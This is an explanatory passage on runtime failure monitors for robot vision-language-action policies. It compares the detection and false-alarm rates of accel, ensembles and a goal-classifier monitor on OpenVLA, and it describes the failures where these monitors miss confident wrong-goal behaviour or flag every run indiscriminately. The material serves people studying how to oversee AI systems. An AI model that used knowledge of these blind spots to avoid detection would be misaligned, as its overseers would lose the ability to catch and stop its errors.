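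Rao and colleagues tested accel in eight simulated settings and on a real two-armed robot, with a false-alarm limit of 10%. It caught between 40% and 94% of failures, with an average of 69%. In the same tests, FIPER averaged 57% and random network distillation alone averaged 45%. The 94% came from the real robot, which had only eight calibration episodes. The conformal rule needs at least nine to guarantee a 10% limit, so the limit was not guaranteed in that test.

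In one failure that accel missed, the robot misread its instruction and turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the correct one. The score stayed low because the policy was confident in its action. An ensemble might have caught this mistake, but only if another member had read the instruction differently.

Another approach is to check which goal the policy is pursuing. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, trained a simple classifier to predict from OpenVLA's internal activations which of ten known tasks the robot would carry out. Their monitor compares the prediction with the instruction, so it can raise an alarm when a policy confidently pursues the wrong goal. Ensemble disagreement would miss this error if every member made the same mistake.

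One test changed the instruction partway through a task. Within 60 steps, the monitor flagged 88% of the runs in which the robot ignored the new instruction and 13% of those in which it complied. A monitor based on action entropy flagged 39% and 7%, respectively. The 10% limit on false alarms did not cover these runs because the calibration episodes contained no changed instructions. A classifier that used only the camera image and the words of the instruction did about as well as the one that used internal activations.

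This monitor failed on negated instructions too. When told not to do a task, OpenVLA did it anyway in 95 of 120 runs and stalled in the other 25. It completed ordinary tasks at about the same rate, which supports the explanation that the policies in the VFD test mostly ignored "do not". The monitor flagged all 95 violations, but it also flagged all 25 stalled runs, so it did no better than a rule that flags every instruction containing "not". It also cannot identify a goal outside the ten tasks on its list.

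A developer could run such a monitor alongside an ensemble and stop the agent if either raises an alarm. To keep the combined false-alarm rate within 5%, each could be allowed 2.5%. With 199 calibration episodes, each threshold would move from the 190th smallest score to the 195th. Each detector would then catch somewhat fewer cases, so the combination is worthwhile only if each catches enough that the other misses.
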